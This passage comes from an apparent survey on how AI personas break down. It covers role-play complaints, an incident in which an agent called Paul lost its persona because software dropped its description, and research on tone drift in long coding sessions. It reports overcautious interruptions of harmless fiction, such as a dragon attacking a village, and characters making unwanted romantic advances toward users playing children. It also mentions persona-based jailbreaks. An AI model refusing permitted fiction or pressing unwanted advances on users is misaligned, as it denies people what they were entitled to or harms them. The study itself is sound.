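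Other complaints were about filters. Young users reported warnings over a dragon attacking a village or a character throwing a punch, which are milder than much of what happens in the games they play. A filter that checks messages is separate from a model that breaks character out of caution, and the two problems need different fixes. They look much the same to users, and the posts rarely show which one was responsible.

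Many scenes broke for reasons unrelated to the assistant persona. Characters forgot the plot, a character in a wheelchair got up and walked, and a 13-year-old complained that every character became jealous whatever its description said. More seriously, characters made unwanted romantic advances, sometimes when the user was playing a child or a sibling. Some users asked for characters that would check for consent first, so they did not object to every interruption. They wanted the model to stop when they were uncomfortable, but it sometimes continued, and it sometimes interrupted fictional events they wanted to play out, such as a dragon burning down a village.

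Blake and colleagues note that lawsuits in 2024 and 2025 linked the suicides of two minors to role-play with AI characters. Character.AI later announced that users under 18 could no longer have open-ended conversations with characters from November 25, 2025. This removes the risk of a companion like Mara, at least for minors who give their real age, but it also prevents them from having open-ended conversations with the dragon.

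We can't estimate from the posts how often any of this happens, because people go to a feedback channel when something annoys them, and the members of an official community are probably among the heaviest users. But the posts are good evidence that broken immersion bothers people enough to write about it, which a fidelity score doesn't measure.

### An agent that stopped being Paul

In February 2026, a personal agent lost its assigned persona although nobody was attacking it or asking for anything harmful. The agent, named Paul, ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user on Discord. Between conversations, software sent it scheduled messages, called heartbeats, to make it check whether anything needed doing. After a series of heartbeats, the user greeted Paul as usual. The agent replied as if Paul were someone else and said it had no direct access to Discord. When the user pointed out that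 they were reading its message on Discord, it went back to talking normally.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) reports no failures in 46 trials with the persona in the system prompt at every turn, including an exact replay of the incident. Fraile Navarro's initial suspicion that the repeated heartbeats had gradually displaced the persona was therefore wrong.

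The cause was in the software around the model, which sent Paul's description when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed. In one two-turn check, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478. The conversation record remained complete, so the model could still read everything Paul had said, but its system prompt no longer contained the instruction to be Paul.

Fraile Navarro then compared sessions with and without the missing description. When the software restated the persona at every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. Each row of the table covers ten sessions in which the software supplied the persona only at the start. The last column also counts replies in which the agent failed to recognize that its user was writing on Discord or gave the standard heartbeat response.

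| Heartbeats before the greeting | Treated Paul as someone else | Any failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 15 | 10 | 10 |

A single heartbeat was enough. If repetition were gradually weakening the persona, more heartbeats should have steadily raised the rate, but they did not.

The missing description did not always cause visible trouble. In another 20 sessions, a conversation with a person, full of details about Paul, replaced the heartbeat, and no agent treated Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro points out that this changed two things at once, because a heartbeat is automated and also contains very little about who Paul is. Lu and colleagues found that the latest message largely determines where a reply falls on the Assistant Axis. That would favor the second explanation, because a request to run a routine check sounds like work for an assistant.

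Fraile Navarro restored the description for the user's greeting in ten sessions, which prevented the confusion in all of them. In five other sessions, restoring it brought Paul back within the same conversation.

### Agents that only seemed to recover

The original incident appeared to end when the user corrected the agent. In the experiments, the same correction restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions. The most common result was that the agent mistook the correction, too, for part of someone else's conversation with Paul.

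Even the recoveries were mostly superficial. When Fraile Navarro asked recovered agents who the user was talking to, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents whose persona had been present throughout. The other recovered agents identified themselves as Claude, and a few explained that Paul was the name of the bot.

Coders had disagreed about some of these replies, so Fraile Navarro revised the categories afterwards. The original categories gave 0 of 18 against 15 of 17, which leads to the same conclusion. The coders disagreed because even the agents that were still Paul mentioned the underlying model, typically by saying that they were Paul, running on Opus 4.5. Lu and colleagues would have counted such an answer as only partial role-playing, since it admits to being an AI. But it is the right answer for an agent like Paul, who is an AI with a name and a job and can be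 honest about the model while remaining Paul.

Another test removed the name from the user's greeting. None of the ten agents showed confusion, but all ten said they were Claude when asked directly, so hearing the name had revealed the change but had not caused it. This also casts some doubt on the 20 sessions in which a conversation about Paul seemed to prevent reversion. Fraile Navarro scored those sessions for visible confusion and does not report asking the agents directly who they were, so some of the agents may have reverted unnoticed.

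Fraile Navarro interprets the return to Claude as a return to the model's trained default, but the model may instead have followed the only instructions it had left. The experiments ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, whose assistant is also called Claude. The tool's own system prompt remained after Paul's description was gone. Running the same sessions in software whose assistant has a different name would help to distinguish between these explanations.

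Either way, the software should be fixed to send the persona at every turn. Someone reported the same defect three months later, and the developers of OpenClaw, the agent framework Paul ran on, then made this the default. Retraining the model to play characters more faithfully would have been a poor substitute. If a game studio's smuggler character keeps turning into an assistant, the studio should check what its program sends before blaming safety training.

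The defect could be a safety problem as well as a nuisance. Fraile Navarro is concerned about agents that accompany patients over months, where a change in persona could affect trust and accountability. A developer might also keep a role's safety instructions in the same block of text as its name and personality. If the software dropped that block, the model would return to its assistant persona and lose the safety rules written for that role.

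Paul's case also shows why both incidents and experiments are needed. Role-play benchmarks are designed to supply the persona correctly, so they would never have found this fault. But the incident by itself supported the false conclusions that heartbeats wear a persona away and that a firm correction brings it back. It took controlled trials to refute them. The trials used one model and one set of software, with the heartbeats sent in quick succession, so they can't show how common the problem is among deployed agents.

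### Tone in long coding sessions

Paul lost an assigned persona, but models can also move away from the assistant persona itself during ordinary work, as *ContextEcho* found in long coding sessions. To measure this without disturbing a session, its researchers copied the conversation at 12 points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was. They also asked the same model the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length. A judge model scored how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3, and drift is the difference between the average scores in the two conditions.

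After the real session, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than after the filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83 points lower, over a quarter of the scale, while Claude Opus 4.1's score hardly changed. All 23 received a session recorded with Claude, so for most of them the test measured the effect of reading another model's conversation.

The drift is fairly mild. An assistant that had no preferences in a fresh chat might say after the session that it likes Python because it gives instant feedback. The judge marks that as a lapse, but many programmers would prefer that answer. Although the models' voice had changed, questions about identity scored near the top of the scale even after real sessions, so the models still presented themselves as AI assistants. In Paul's apparent recoveries, by contrast, the voice was normal but the stated identity was wrong.

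The size of the effect is also in doubt. Across 57 sessions, the main judge's scores dropped by an average of 0.165 points, but scores from five judge models differed even on the direction of the effect, and their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. The ranking of models was steadier, and counts of hedging phrases and expressions of preference, which don't depend on a judge, also changed.

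Real coding content in general seems to cause the shift, since shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect. The shift appeared by the first measurement and then declined slightly. It persisted when the software compressed a long conversation into a summary, with an average change of only −0.03 points across 169 summaries.

The reminder that restored the assistant's tone was about 78 tokens long. It stated that the model was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and no opinions about the user, and gave an example of a correctly formatted one-line command. Scores rose almost to the maximum in nearly all the models. The reminder practically dictates the answers that the judge scores highly, which makes this result less impressive. A model whose prompt says it has no preferences will naturally repeat that when asked for its favorite language.

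A fairer test used four output formats that the reminder had not demonstrated. Compliance rose by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo exchange with the same structure and no persona content raised it just as much. A short, orderly exchange apparently improves formatting whether or not it describes the model's persona. A developer who sees tidier replies after adding such a reminder therefore has no reason to conclude that the model is more firmly anchored to its assistant persona, let alone harder to jailbreak.

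The drift caused practical problems for programmers in some settings. After the real session, the four Anthropic models were more likely to add unwanted text when told to output a single command, and several other models wrote far longer answers. When the models continued the same task with tools, the session helped because it contained the file names and error messages they needed. Starting a new session would restore the assistant's tone but lose that information.

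An extension in September 2026 covered newer models and found that they are evidently not all more stable. Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, more than any of the original 23, while GPT-6 hardly drifted and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between. The persona-based jailbreak experiments described above tested none of these three, and most used small or older open models. There is therefore better evidence on how the tone of recent models changes after hours of coding than on whether a villain persona still gets harmful help from them.
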